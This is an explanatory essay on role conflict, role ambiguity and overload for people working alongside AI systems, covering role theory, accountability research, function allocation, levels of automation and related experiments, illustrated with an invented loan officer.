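# Role conflict and role overload in human-AI teams, and how the division of duties shapes perceived accountability

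## Roles, authority and accountability at work

In a human-AI team, a person and an AI system share a task. For example, software ranks job applicants, flags suspicious scans or recommends credit decisions, and a person checks the result. The division of duties determines who does each part of the work, who may overrule whom, and who answers for a bad outcome. Managers sometimes decide these points deliberately, but often they follow from how the software was bought and installed. Two bodies of research bear on how these arrangements affect the person. Organisational psychologists study role stress, the strain that arises when the expectations attached to a job are unclear, incompatible or too many. Accountability researchers study who expects to justify a decision and whom others hold to account for it. Both fields are decades older than present AI systems, and their basic findings come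 from workplaces without AI.

In an invented example, a loan officer at a bank works with an AI system that reads each application, gives it a risk score and recommends approval or refusal. The officer can accept, change or reject the recommendation, and she signs every decision. The bank measures her on speed. It expects forty signed decisions in an eight-hour day, or twelve minutes for each, but reading a file thoroughly takes about twenty. In her job description, which predates the system, her only stated duty is to decide on applications.

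### Role theory

The terms for the loan officer's situation come from *Organizational Stress*, a 1964 book by Robert Kahn and colleagues. *The Relationship Between Role Conflict and Ambiguity and Types of Communication*, a master's thesis by Olsson (1986), describes their model in detail. A role is the set of duties, powers and standards that other people, called role senders, expect of a person in a position. The loan officer's role senders include her branch manager, the bank's compliance department, the regulator and the applicants.

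According to Kahn and colleagues, a role forms through a repeating cycle called the role episode. Role senders use instructions, targets, praise or complaints to communicate how they expect a person to behave. The person receives some version of these expectations and complies, tries to persuade the senders to change their demands, or avoids the problem. The senders watch the response and adjust. They may apply more pressure if the person only partly complies, or ease it if she is visibly distressed.

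A sender's expectations can differ from what the person believes they are, and Kraut, in a 1966 study that Olsson describes, treated that gap as a separate form of conflict. The compliance department may sincerely expect the officer to read every file in full, but if the only figure she sees each week is her count of signed decisions, she may reasonably conclude that the bank wants something else.

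Role conflict exists when meeting one expectation makes it harder, or impossible, to meet another. Kahn and colleagues distinguished four basic kinds:

- *Intrasender conflict* comes from a single person. Their example is a supervisor who asks for material that normal channels cannot supply and also forbids going round those channels.
- *Intersender conflict* sets one sender against another. The loan officer's manager wants the queue cleared, and the compliance department wants evidence of independent judgement in each file.
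- *Inter-role conflict* arises between two positions that the same person holds, typically employee and parent.
- *Person-role conflict* sets the demands of the job against the person's own needs or values, as when the officer must sign a refusal that she thinks unfair.

Role ambiguity is a lack of clear information about what one should do or how others will judge it. The information may be missing, open to several readings, or clear at first but soon out of date. The loan officer's role is ambiguous because nobody has told her whether signing means that she assessed the application herself or only that she saw nothing absurd in the recommendation.

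Role overload means having more responsibilities than a person's time and abilities allow. Kahn and colleagues classified it as a form of intersender conflict, because each demand may be legitimate even though the total is impossible to meet. Later researchers mostly treat it as a third stressor, alongside conflict and ambiguity. Overload can be roughly distinguished from conflict by whether more time or a second officer would solve the problem. Forty files at twenty minutes each take more than thirteen hours, a problem that extra staff would solve. But if one sender tells the officer to follow the system unless she finds a clear error, and another tells her to form her own view first, more time would not reconcile the two instructions.

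These conditions were common long before anyone worked with AI. Olsson reports that in national surveys by Kahn and colleagues, nearly half of respondents faced some form of role conflict and over 30 per cent faced some form of ambiguity.

### How questionnaires measure role stress

Most of the evidence comes from one questionnaire. Rizzo, House and Lirtzman (1970) wrote scales for role conflict and role ambiguity and tested them on managers, whose answers separated into two distinct factors. QIC-WD's *Role Stress*, a 2022 research summary from an American centre for workforce development, describes the resulting questionnaire as having six items on ambiguity and eight on conflict. A typical ambiguity item reads "I know what my responsibilities are", and a typical conflict item reads "I receive incompatible requests from two or more people". Respondents mark their agreement, commonly on a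 seven-point scale, and the researcher computes one score for each stressor.

As the two sample items show, the main weakness is that a habit of agreeing with statements can make the two stressors look more separate than they are. The ambiguity items describe clarity, so the researcher has to reverse their scores (a 7 counts as a 1), as in the scoring key of McGraw Hill's *Self Exercise*, a classroom version. The conflict items describe trouble and need no reversal. A respondent who tends to agree with any statement therefore scores low on ambiguity and high on conflict, whatever her job is like.

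The items on ambiguity are also mostly about oneself, while those on conflict are largely about what other people do. Admitting that one does not know one's own responsibilities is more embarrassing than reporting that others make incompatible requests. *An Analysis of Role Conflict and Ambiguity Scales*, which tested the instrument on 540 people in five samples, found that the wish to look good biased the ambiguity answers but not the conflict answers. If the same holds for professionals who review an AI system's work, surveys will tend to understate how unsure these professionals are of their duties.

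Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Jackson and Schuler (1985), in *A Meta-analysis and Conceptual Critique of Research on Role Ambiguity and Role Conflict*, knew of the criticisms and still judged the scales satisfactory. Bowling and colleagues (2017) thought the problems serious enough to write new scales, which are printed in full in Wright State University's *Role Stressor Scales*. There are six items for role conflict and six for role ambiguity. In each set, agreement indicates more stress on three items and less on the other three, so a habit of agreeing largely cancels out. "I have to deal with competing demands at work" is a conflict item, and "My job duties are clearly defined" is a reversed ambiguity item. However, none of the new conflict items mentions the person's values, so a reviewer whose only complaint is that she signs decisions she thinks are wrong could score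 low. Researchers have since begun asking people who use AI at work similar questions about their roles.

Questionnaires have not cleanly separated the four kinds of conflict either. *Development of a Measure of Role Conflict* reports an attempt to build a scale for all four, starting from 224 candidate items. The pilot data supported three dimensions, but 65 people answering 96 items is weak evidence for either three or four. Olsson cites a 1976 study that did distinguish intrasender, intersender and person-role conflict, as well as overload. The four kinds are more useful as a checklist for examining a job than as quantities to measure, because they are hard to measure reliably.

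### What role stress goes with

Jackson and Schuler pooled the correlations from 96 articles. They reported each average correlation both as observed and after a correction that estimates its value with error-free measures and the full range of respondents. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of variation that two measures have in common, so two measures with a correlation of .30 share 9 per cent of their variation.

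| Correlate | Role ambiguity: observed (corrected) | Role conflict: observed (corrected) |
|---|---|---|
| Tension or anxiety | .30 (.47) | .28 (.43) |
| General job satisfaction | −.30 (−.46) | −.31 (−.48) |
| Intention to leave | .18 (.29) | .21 (.34) |
| Performance, objective measures | −.08 (−.10) | .01 (.02) |
| Performance, rated by others | −.08 (−.12) | −.07 (−.11) |
| Performance, rated by oneself | −.24 (−.37) | −.02 (−.03) |
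| Feedback from others | −.35 (−.58) | −.18 (−.31) |
| Participation in decisions | −.36 (−.55) | −.24 (−.37) |
| Written rules and procedures | −.31 (−.49) | −.07 (−.11) |

The links to strain are moderate and similar for both stressors. The links to performance are weak or absent, except that people who reported more ambiguity also rated their own performance lower. In that case, the same person supplied both ratings. In these data, people with unclear or incompatible duties are tenser and less satisfied, but their supervisors see little difference in their work. The results also vary widely between studies. For the link between ambiguity and tension, statistical artefacts accounted for only about a fifth of this variation, which suggests that the kind of job or person matters a good deal.

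Later syntheses put more emphasis on performance. *A Meta-Analysis of Work Demand Stressors and Job Performance* (Gilboa, Shirom and colleagues, 2008) combined 169 samples with 35,265 employees and found that every stressor it examined, including overload, correlated negatively with performance on average. QIC-WD's summary of that work describes the relationship as moderate for role ambiguity and modest for role conflict.

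The effect of overload is the least settled of the three. *Role Overload and Work Performance* cites several meta-analyses that found no significant relationship with performance. It suggests that some people take a heavy load as a challenge and work harder, while others experience it as an obstacle, so the effects cancel out in the average. That explanation fits jobs in which effort shows in the output, but it is less reassuring for checking work, where someone can keep up the number of items checked by looking less closely at each one.

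In the largest synthesis so far, published in 2026, Sawhney and colleagues combined 515 studies covering nearly 800,000 workers. Sawhney told the press that ambiguity was the most harmful of the three stressors for most outcomes. Dunham (2026), in *Workload isn’t the problem. This is the top workplace stressor*, writes that ambiguity "alone is responsible for" 80.7 per cent of the decline in task performance. Ambiguity can hardly cause that much of all lost performance. The figure is more probably its share of what the three stressors jointly explain, which may be small.

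The literature is still weakest on cause and effect. Almost all the studies that Jackson and Schuler pooled were one-time surveys, so anxiety may lead employees to see more ambiguity, or poor performance may lead to confusing instructions, rather than the reverse. Forty years later, *Time versus nature* (2025), which followed 101 full-time workers through ten surveys in a year, noted that few studies had directly examined the role of time. One exception is Jackson's field experiment with hospital nursing staff, published in 1983. She increased their participation in decisions, and the change was only weakly related to ambiguity and conflict after three months, but moderately related after six. She reasoned that participation tells people what others expect, which reduces ambiguity, and gives them some influence over those expectations, which reduces conflict.

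Written rules are associated with much less role ambiguity but hardly any less role conflict. Jackson and Schuler cite evidence that formal rules can increase conflict for employees with strong professional norms, because the rules and the norms require different things. A bank that writes down exactly what its loan officer must do with each recommendation would probably make her duties clearer, but she could still find them impossible to combine.

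### Authority, responsibility and accountability

Role theory describes what people expect of a loan officer. It does not cover who actually makes a loan decision or who faces the consequences of a bad one. In everyday language, people use "responsible" for both.

An agent has *authority* when it performs a function or makes a decision and has the power to do so. It has *responsibility* when it must answer for an outcome under an organisation's rules or the law. The same person often has both, but not always. In the bank, the AI system performs the risk assessment, but the officer who signs answers for the loan. This is an authority-responsibility mismatch, in which one agent performs a function and another must answer for its outcome. The officer's power to reject a recommendation formally narrows the mismatch, but whether it does so in practice depends on whether twelve minutes is enough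 time to use that power.

*Causal responsibility* is the degree to which the person's input in fact determined the result, regardless of the rules. If the officer would have signed whatever the system recommended, her causal responsibility for the outcome is close to zero, even though she has full formal responsibility. *Legal liability* is narrower than responsibility. It is exposure to a penalty or a claim for compensation that a court or regulator can enforce. Depending on the jurisdiction and the contract, the bank may be liable while the officer faces only discipline from her employer.

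*Perceived accountability* is the belief that someone will have to justify an action or outcome. It is *felt* when it concerns oneself and *attributed* when it concerns someone else. For example, a loan officer may feel answerable for a loan decision she did not influence, while the rejected applicant blames the bank or the software.

The standard psychological account of felt accountability comes from Philip Tetlock, later with Jennifer Lerner. *Accountability theory*, an entry in TheorizeIt's online catalogue of research theories, distinguishes the everyday virtue of being willing to accept responsibility from the psychological process, in which a person may have to explain her actions to someone who has the right to judge them and can reward or punish her. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) pointed out that even a simple accountability experiment combines several elements: another person is present,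 the work can be traced to the individual, and she expects it to be evaluated against some standard, with consequences. Software designers can build several of these elements into a user interface.

People who expect to explain how they reached a decision are predicted to think more carefully as they make it, but Tetlock's own research shows that this is only one response. In a 1989 paper, he, Skitka and Boettger distinguished conformity (moving towards the audience's known view), complexity (weighing more considerations) and bolstering (adding reasons for a position already taken). The response depends largely on what people know about the audience and whether they have already committed to a position.

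For the loan officer, what she is evaluated on matters as much as whether she is evaluated. Her signature makes every decision traceable to her, but her manager sees her count of decisions every day, while a bad loan may take a year or more to show. On Tetlock's account, she has a much stronger reason to be able to justify a slow afternoon than any particular decision she signed.

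## How work is divided between people and machines

In the invented bank, software scores each application and recommends a decision, and the loan officer checks and signs. Engineers use the term *function allocation* for deciding whether a human or a machine performs each part of the work. Researchers have studied it since the early 1950s, in air traffic control, cockpits, power stations and cars. Most of their evidence therefore comes from older automation, and it concerns performance and workload far more than role stress.

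### The Fitts list

In 1951, a group of psychologists led by Paul Fitts wrote a report for the US National Research Council on designing a future air traffic control system. The report contains 11 short statements about what people and machines each do better, which later writers named the Fitts list. According to the version in the engineer Thomas Sheridan's textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, people are better at inductive reasoning, judgement, and storing information for long periods and recalling the relevant parts. Machines are better at deductive reasoning, responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely.

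A designer applies the list by breaking a job into functions and comparing the two agents on each. Three of the entries would divide the loan officer's job as follows:

- *Deductive reasoning* favours the machine. If the bank refuses any loan whose repayments exceed a fixed share of income, software can apply that rule to every file without a slip.
- *Inductive reasoning* favours the person. The officer has seen many applicants with irregular earnings, and can tell that this one probably does seasonal work and is not in financial trouble.
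- *Judgement* favours the person. Someone has to decide whether an applicant who narrowly fails the rule has a good enough explanation.

Taken literally, the list would give the officer all of the interpretation, but the bank's system does some of it by estimating risk from past cases, which is inductive reasoning. In 1951, Fitts and his co-authors knew of no machine that could do this, though they expected something of the kind and warned that nobody could foresee what engineers would build. Machine learning is now largely a method for inductive reasoning, and language models can also read an applicant's letter of explanation and draft a reply. A designer who uses the list today has to check each entry against the particular system.

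### Leftover allocation

Many designers skip the comparison between people and machines, automating whatever they can and leaving the rest to a person. This practice is known as leftover allocation. In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, Cummings (2014) writes that the predominant view among engineers is to automate as much as possible. She writes that many control engineers see the human as a disturbance that good design should remove. Others reluctantly accept a person in the system because a regulator requires one or because something rare might go wrong.

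A milder version of the same logic appears in formal methods. *Function Allocation* (2025), a conference paper from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with two questions: whether full automation is mandatory, for example for safety, and whether it is achievable. Designers need to divide the work only if either answer is no. The method thus starts from a system without people and assigns them the work that remains.

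The leftover tasks may have nothing in common except that they are hard to automate. At the bank, they might include reading illegible payslips, dealing with angry applicants, deciding cases that the software cannot score, and signing off. Nobody designed these tasks as a job, so nobody asked whether they fit into a day or whether the person doing them will stay competent. That person also tends to answer for the result, since a bank cannot discipline software.

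### Levels and stages of automation

The Fitts list assigns each function wholly to one agent. In 1978, Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying the remote control of undersea vehicles, described a range of arrangements between fully manual and fully automatic. Cummings gives the ten-level version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used in 2000:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
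| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
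| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

Cummings notes that the scale mainly describes authority over the final decision. The loan officer works at level 5. If the bank changed the software to send out every recommendation she had not rejected within twelve minutes, she would be at level 6. Her screen might look almost the same and her name would still be on the letter, but not responding would now count as approval.

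The levels of automation scale leaves out who must answer for a decision. *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, a trade-press article in EE World Online about a journal issue on the subject, includes this omission among the engineer David Kaber's criticisms. The scale also leaves out how many decisions a person handles, so an officer who approves forty recommendations a day and one who approves four hundred are both at level 5.

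In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens added a second dimension, the stage of the work at which the machine helps. They distinguished four stages, which a hospital can illustrate:

- *Information acquisition*: a monitor alerts the staff to a patient's abnormal symptoms.
- *Information analysis*: software combines the symptoms into a diagnosis.
- *Decision and action selection*: software recommends a treatment.
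- *Action implementation*: an infusion pump delivers the drug.

Each stage can have its own level of automation. For example, a physician may choose the treatment entirely by herself after a fully automatic diagnosis. Rating the stages separately also describes the loan officer's position better than a single number would. The software gathers and analyses the information with almost no input from her. She must then approve or reject the loan, so she has authority over the decision but little part in the two stages that would give her grounds for making it.

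Critics complained that the original levels didn't help designers choose among them. O'Reilly says that Sheridan and Verplank never intended the levels for that purpose. Later researchers nevertheless tried to find out what happens to people as the level of automation rises.

### The ironies of automation

The best-known account of how automation divides work between people and machines is a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, "Ironies of Automation" (1983), about industrial processes and flight decks. She argued that designers automate partly because they regard human operators as unreliable, yet leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operators also gain two new duties, watching the automation and taking over when it fails, both of which are harder than they sound.

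An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill and an up-to-date understanding of the process. People acquire both by doing the work, which the automation now does. The operator also takes over only when something has gone wrong, so she needs more than ordinary skill despite having had little practice.

People struggle to watch a display on which almost nothing happens. Cummings puts the limit of sustained attention at about 20 to 30 minutes. Checking the machine's decisions is also difficult. If a designer installs a computer because it decides faster or uses more information than a person, the operator cannot repeat its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

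The paper is an argument from the psychology of skill, supported by examples rather than an experiment. Part of the argument depends on how quickly a decision is needed. A power station cannot wait while an operator works through a calculation, but a loan application can wait until tomorrow, so a loan officer with enough time could repeat the whole assessment. The point about skill applies more directly to the officer, who may gradually lose the knowledge she needs to recognise a bad recommendation if she stops assessing files herself.

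### Testing the trade-off

Experiments on this question usually give groups different amounts of automation and then make the automation fail. Endsley and Kiris (1995) had people make navigation decisions at five levels of automation, from none to full. After the system failed, those who had worked with full automation did worst, according to MITRE's *Lessons lost automation in aviation definition of automation*, which reproduces the results.

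Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the conditions within each experiment by *degree of automation*, which increases with a higher level, a later stage or a larger number of automated stages. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while the system works, but to make performance worse when it fails. They called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. They also expected more automation to reduce *situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of what the process and the automation are doing.

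Few of the original articles reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysts also ranked the conditions on each outcome, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They then used Kendall's tau to compare each ranking with the conditions' ranking by degree of automation. Tau is 1 if an outcome always rises with the degree of automation, −1 if it always falls, and 0 if there is no relation.

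| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | One-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance on the automated task | 16 | .51 | < .001 |
| Performance by hand after the automation broke down | 9 | −.34 | .03 |
| Routine performance on a second task | 8 | .29 | .04 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 | .049 |
| Workload as people rated it | 12 | −.24 | .056 |

The evidence that more automation helps during routine work is strong. The evidence that it hurts after a breakdown is less consistent: five experiments found this, three found essentially no relation, and one found the opposite. The result for workload narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance: six experiments found that people felt less loaded with more automation, four found no difference, and two found that they felt more loaded. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and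 Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some earlier studies in which automation produced unsuitable levels of workload and others in which workload was about the same as in manual driving. Managers cannot assume that a person's load falls in proportion to the work the machine takes over.

Because the method discards the size of each effect, a tau of .51 does not indicate how many minutes a system saves, nor does −.34 indicate how much worse people do when it fails. "Breakdown" here means that the automation stopped and the person had to resume the task by hand, so it does not cover AI software that keeps running but gives bad advice. The meta-analysis counted the error of following such advice as a sign of poor situation awareness. The result for awareness, though only just significant, may therefore be more relevant to someone reviewing an AI system's output.

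The most practical finding came from six experiments that compared software that analyses the situation with software that also chooses the action. When software chose the action, routine performance tended to improve (average tau = .68), but performance after a breakdown tended to get worse (average tau = −.90). Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people should keep some part in choosing actions wherever a failure would be serious. They also rejected Endsley and Kiris's suggestion that a medium level of automation is best, because every increase seemed to add some risk.

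If the boundary is real, a system that recommends a loan decision is riskier than one that only summarises the file. However, the figure of −.90 is based on very little data. According to the meta-analysts' table, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and Onnasch and Manzey, two of the four meta-analysts, co-wrote both. The boundary is a plausible hypothesis that needs independent tests.

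### Do the models predict real work?

Kaber, who had spent much of his career on levels of automation, published a critical review of them in 2018. He acknowledged that results conflict and that the models often fail to describe how operators behave, and he proposed improving the models. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) called for detailed descriptions of how people respond to each level, which researchers could use to build finer frameworks for designers. Wickens (2017), in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, also defended the approach and argued that simplified and extended versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

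Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, accepted much of Kaber's diagnosis but thought the whole approach might have to be abandoned. They pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used anyone other than students. In those four, the correlations between automation and routine performance were −.82, 0, 0 and 1, which average close to zero. Only one of the four measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation. Given 65 years of imprecise predictions, they suspected that the concepts were faulty and that more data would not help.

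Jamieson and Skraaning also described professionals who had tried the levels and given them up. Several airlines began with rigid definitions of each level for their pilots, but dropped them because pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit an ordered scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether any of the engineers present found the levels useful, and nobody said yes. Jamieson and Skraaning had themselves worked on plans for highly automated nuclear plants, where they needed to know, for example, whether one crew member or the whole crew should communicate with an automated agent. They found no useful guidance on this question about roles in the research on levels.

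Their critique also drew on their own realistic experiment, later published in full as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020). Licensed nuclear operating crews carried out procedures in a full-scale simulator with different degrees of automation. Situation awareness increased with automation, contrary to the prediction. They found no effect on workload or on performance during failures.

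Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in real settings, but raised several objections to the experiment. The most serious was that the automation never failed. A valve in the simulated plant failed, but the computerised system that helped crews follow procedures kept working, and such a system might well help people deal with a faulty valve. Operators answered an awareness questionnaire about which measurements were important, whereas the theory concerns whether they know the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may also have been too small to detect an effect. Operators also reported feeling more "out of the loop" as automation increased, which fits the prediction.

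The objection about the valve is persuasive, so the experiment does not refute the lumberjack effect. But there is still almost no evidence for the effect among professionals doing their own jobs. A designer who relies on it for them is extrapolating from students with a few hours of training.

The argument also showed that researchers had defined failure narrowly. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) later separated faults in the automation itself from two other problems: failures in what the automation depends on, such as a sensor that feeds it false readings, and breakdowns that arise because the design does not suit its users. They argued that experiments had dealt almost exclusively with the first kind. At the bank, a forged payslip would cause a kind of failure that experiments have neglected, because the software would process it as designed and still make the wrong recommendation.

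### Does automation transfer work or change it?

All of these methods assume that a designer can give a person's function to a machine without much changing the rest of the job. Sidney Dekker and David Woods (2002) rejected this assumption, which they called the substitution myth. They argued that when a machine takes over a function, people's work changes and new strengths and weaknesses appear, often ones that designers do not anticipate. On their account, designers therefore cannot treat the strengths and weaknesses of people and computers as fixed and trade them against each other. They advised developers to ask how to make automated systems good team players instead of asking who does what. *Towards a human centric taxonomy of automation types* also contrasts a "who does what" perspective with a "how to work together" perspective.

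The loan officer's case supports the objection. She used to assess applications herself, and now she must judge whether the software's assessment is sound without having made her own. This is a new task, so the bank did not simply reduce her workload by transferring a function to the software. None of the 11 entries in the Fitts list covers this task, because it exists only once the work has been divided. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy reports on new papers in which its researchers make a similar argument, that automating with AI is not a simple matter of replacing people with agents.

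Joost de Winter and Dimitra Dodou defended the Fitts list against this and other attacks. They treated it as a scientific theory that explains which functions end up automated, and judged it by criteria from the philosophy of science, including plausibility, simplicity and generality. They argued that it captures the main regularity in automation, which is that designers automate a function when a machine does it better and otherwise have little reason to. In their view, more elaborate methods fit particular cases but few others, and theories about teamwork are hard to test and do not tell engineers whether to automate something. Gavan Lintern, another critic of Dekker and Woods, thought that researchers who gave up function allocation could not expect engineers to take them seriously.

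De Winter and Dodou also showed that the 1951 report was far more careful than its reputation suggests. Fitts and his co-authors doubted that people could monitor complex machines and take over during a breakdown. They predicted that pilots who relied on the autopilot would lose manual skill, and they wanted human tasks to be active ones. Bainbridge's paper made the same main points three decades later. Fitts was less attached to the list than his defenders are, and by 1962 he was calling the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

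The list describes fairly well what engineers automate. This is a limited claim, since engineers are unlikely to install a machine that does the job worse. The list may also predict what a bank will automate without showing whether the officer's remaining duties make a workable job. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that it leaves out stress, time pressure, job satisfaction and the organisation around the work. These factors matter most for role conflict and overload.

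### Tests with robots and AI

*Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025) tested the list on blending, a kind of polishing that a person and a robot arm perform with the same tool. Blending consists of two functions, positioning the tool over the damage and pressing with the right force. Twenty-six people removed simulated damage from a screen under all four possible allocations: they did both functions, positioned the tool while the robot pressed, pressed while the robot positioned the tool, or supervised while the robot did both. Pressing on undamaged or already repaired areas created new damage. When supervising, participants had to press a button to stop errors that the researchers had built into the robot's path.

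The researchers took the list to mean that the person should position and the robot should press. With this arrangement, participants caused less new damage than with the reverse, found the work less physically demanding and less frustrating, and rated the system as more useful and satisfying. They took about as long either way. They also preferred this arrangement to doing everything by hand, although they were no faster or more accurate with it.

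Mol and colleagues conclude that the results support Fitts. But of the four arrangements, the one in which the robot did both functions was the fastest and caused the least new damage, so the robot, which the researchers had tuned to work near the limits of human performance, can hardly have been bad at positioning. When the robot positioned and the person pressed, the problem was probably coordination. Mol and colleagues themselves suggest that participants had to keep adjusting their force to a movement they did not control. That explanation fits Dekker and Woods at least as well as Fitts.

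The participants' sense of autonomy fell somewhat when the robot took over control of the force, and much further when it took over control of the position. Mol and colleagues suggest that people feel in charge when they determine where the work goes next. Supervisors reported the lowest workload but felt the least useful and engaged, yet they accepted the system about as readily as working by hand. They had supervised for only five short trials, and might have felt differently after a month. The sample was also small and mostly male, and the autonomy questionnaire was new.

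None of this research measured accountability. Mol and colleagues asked participants how autonomous and useful they felt, but not who should be held accountable for a damaged surface. The outcomes in the 2014 meta-analysis were performance, workload and situation awareness, and the nuclear experiment's measures came from the same model. The Fitts list, the ten levels and the arguments of Bainbridge and of Dekker and Woods are not measurements. This research can therefore suggest when a reviewer will miss an error, but it cannot show whether she will feel accountable for it or whether others will blame her.

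For language models and similar AI systems, researchers seem to have produced more schemes for dividing tasks than experiments comparing them. *Designing by Degree* combines levels of automation with team design patterns for teams in which control must shift between people and machines during the work, and it requires these shifts to preserve accountability. Tariq and colleagues (2024) proposed a framework with three modes. The AI system handles a case alone when it is confident, passes it to a person when it is not, and explores it with the person when both are unsure. Other researchers have begun to try out criteria for choosing among these modes in real workflows.

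Passing only the uncertain cases to a person may be a sensible use of their time, but it is also leftover allocation applied to cases instead of functions. If the bank adopted it, the loan officer would no longer see the straightforward applications, which are the quickest to check and show her what a normal file looks like. The files that reached her would take longer on average, so she would find it even harder to meet a twelve-minute target set when easy and hard files arrived together.

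## When nobody has said who does what

Role ambiguity has traditionally come from supervisors and colleagues who give too little information. An AI system adds another source, because people may not know where their part of the work ends and the system's begins. For example, before her bank installed its software, a loan officer did the whole assessment herself, so it was clear what her signature meant. Her job description still lists only one duty, deciding on applications, and she has had to infer the rest from her manager's complaints.

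### What AI makes unclear

Tao, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Human–AI collaboration role ambiguity and university teachers’ professional identity*, describe what teachers may not know when they work with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code on request. Similar questions arise at the bank:

- *What may she delegate?* The officer could ask a chatbot to summarise an applicant's letter of explanation, but no rule tells her whether she must still read the letter.
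- *Who verifies?* The software reads the applicant's income off a payslip. The officer may assume that technical staff test its accuracy, while they assume that she compares each figure with the document.
- *Who decides when she and the system disagree?* She can reject a recommendation, but she may not know how strong her reasons must be.
- *How will others judge the work?* If a chatbot drafts a clear and courteous refusal letter, her manager may give her credit for it or mark her down for not writing it herself.

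The question about disagreement is hard to answer because advice and orders can look identical on a screen. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), which examines workplace AI in healthcare, finance and management, distinguishes them by what an organisation expects of someone who departs from the output. In the healthcare cases, evaluating and overriding the system was part of normal professional practice. In the management cases, the organisation expected workers to follow the output and justify any departure. The loan officer does not know which applies to her. If the compliance department wants a written explanation for every rejected recommendation and none for an accepted one, her position is closer to that of the workers in the management cases, and she may find this out only after rejecting a few recommendations.

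Some professionals decide for themselves who does what. INSEAD Knowledge's *Unravelling the Deep Tensions of Human-AI Collaboration*, an article about a study of medical imaging in Danish hospitals, reports that clinicians often responded to unclear responsibility by making their own assessment before consulting the AI system, so that they still felt in charge of the judgement. A colleague with the same job title who consulted the system first could end up doing rather different work.

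With a human colleague, the officer could ask who was doing what, and she would know the colleague's position and past record. *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (2026) points out that AI systems lack the reputations, role expectations and accountability structures that help people make sense of a colleague's errors.

Unclear roles can also stop a project before anyone uses the system. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 33 designers and developers at three large technology companies about when they would build a large language model into their work. The interviewers did not suggest any roles for the model, but participants kept distinguishing between a tool, whose suggestions a person accepts or rejects, and a teammate, which contributes to the reasoning. They could say who owned a decision made with a tool, but were unsure who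 owned the outcome or answered for errors when the model was a teammate. Some teams narrowed the model's task or added reviews until its role was clear, and others dropped the idea even though they saw potential performance gains. The interviews show how these practitioners reason, but not how often unclear roles stop a project.

### Why general-purpose systems make it worse

Zhang, Zhang and Dong (2026), in *Dual pathways of generative AI use*, contrast generative AI with a spreadsheet, which performs calculations, so people know which part of the job it does. A chatbot can draft, summarise, analyse and advise, and these tasks overlap with the thinking and writing that employees regard as their own work. One page of instructions could cover the bank's scoring software, because it does one thing at one point in the process. The officer could use a chatbot at any point, including for purposes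 nobody at the bank has thought of.

How a system is introduced also affects whether anyone assigns duties. Scoring software requires a contract and an installation project, which give someone a chance to ask who will check the results. But an employee can start using a chatbot before any manager has said what they expect.

This argument is plausible, but the survey by Zhang and colleagues did not test it. They asked only about general-purpose tools that employees use voluntarily, and they acknowledge that specialised or compulsory systems may affect roles differently. Single-function software can also create plenty of ambiguity, as it has for the loan officer.

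### A boundary that moves during the task

The division of work at the bank stays the same from one file to the next, but in a partly automated car it can change several times in one journey. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (full). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible for the driving. At Level 3, she may stop watching the road but must be able to take over when alerted. Because the car steers itself at both levels, they can feel similar to the driver even though her duties are very different.

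*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) gives the example of a car that can operate at Level 4, without supervision, in only a few areas. If it leaves one of these areas for a Level 2 area, the driver must start watching the road and the system. If it enters an area where no automation works, she must also take over the steering and speed. Merat and Louw add that some manufacturers change the software remotely, so a driver's understanding of the car can go out of date.

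People also disagree about what a driver takes back when she intervenes. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2024), in *Who is performing the driving tasks after interventions?*, surveyed 838 licensed drivers online. For a Level 2 car, 87 per cent thought a driver who pressed the brake would then control the speed, and 77 per cent thought she would also be steering. Opinions were mixed on who would control the speed after she turned the wheel, and on who would steer after she pressed the accelerator. For a Level 3 car, respondents more often expected the automation to remain in charge. Nearly half had never used adaptive cruise control, so many were probably guessing. Experience might not have helped much, though. The researchers compared owner's manuals from nine manufacturers and found that the function the brake pedal switches off varies by brand and model.

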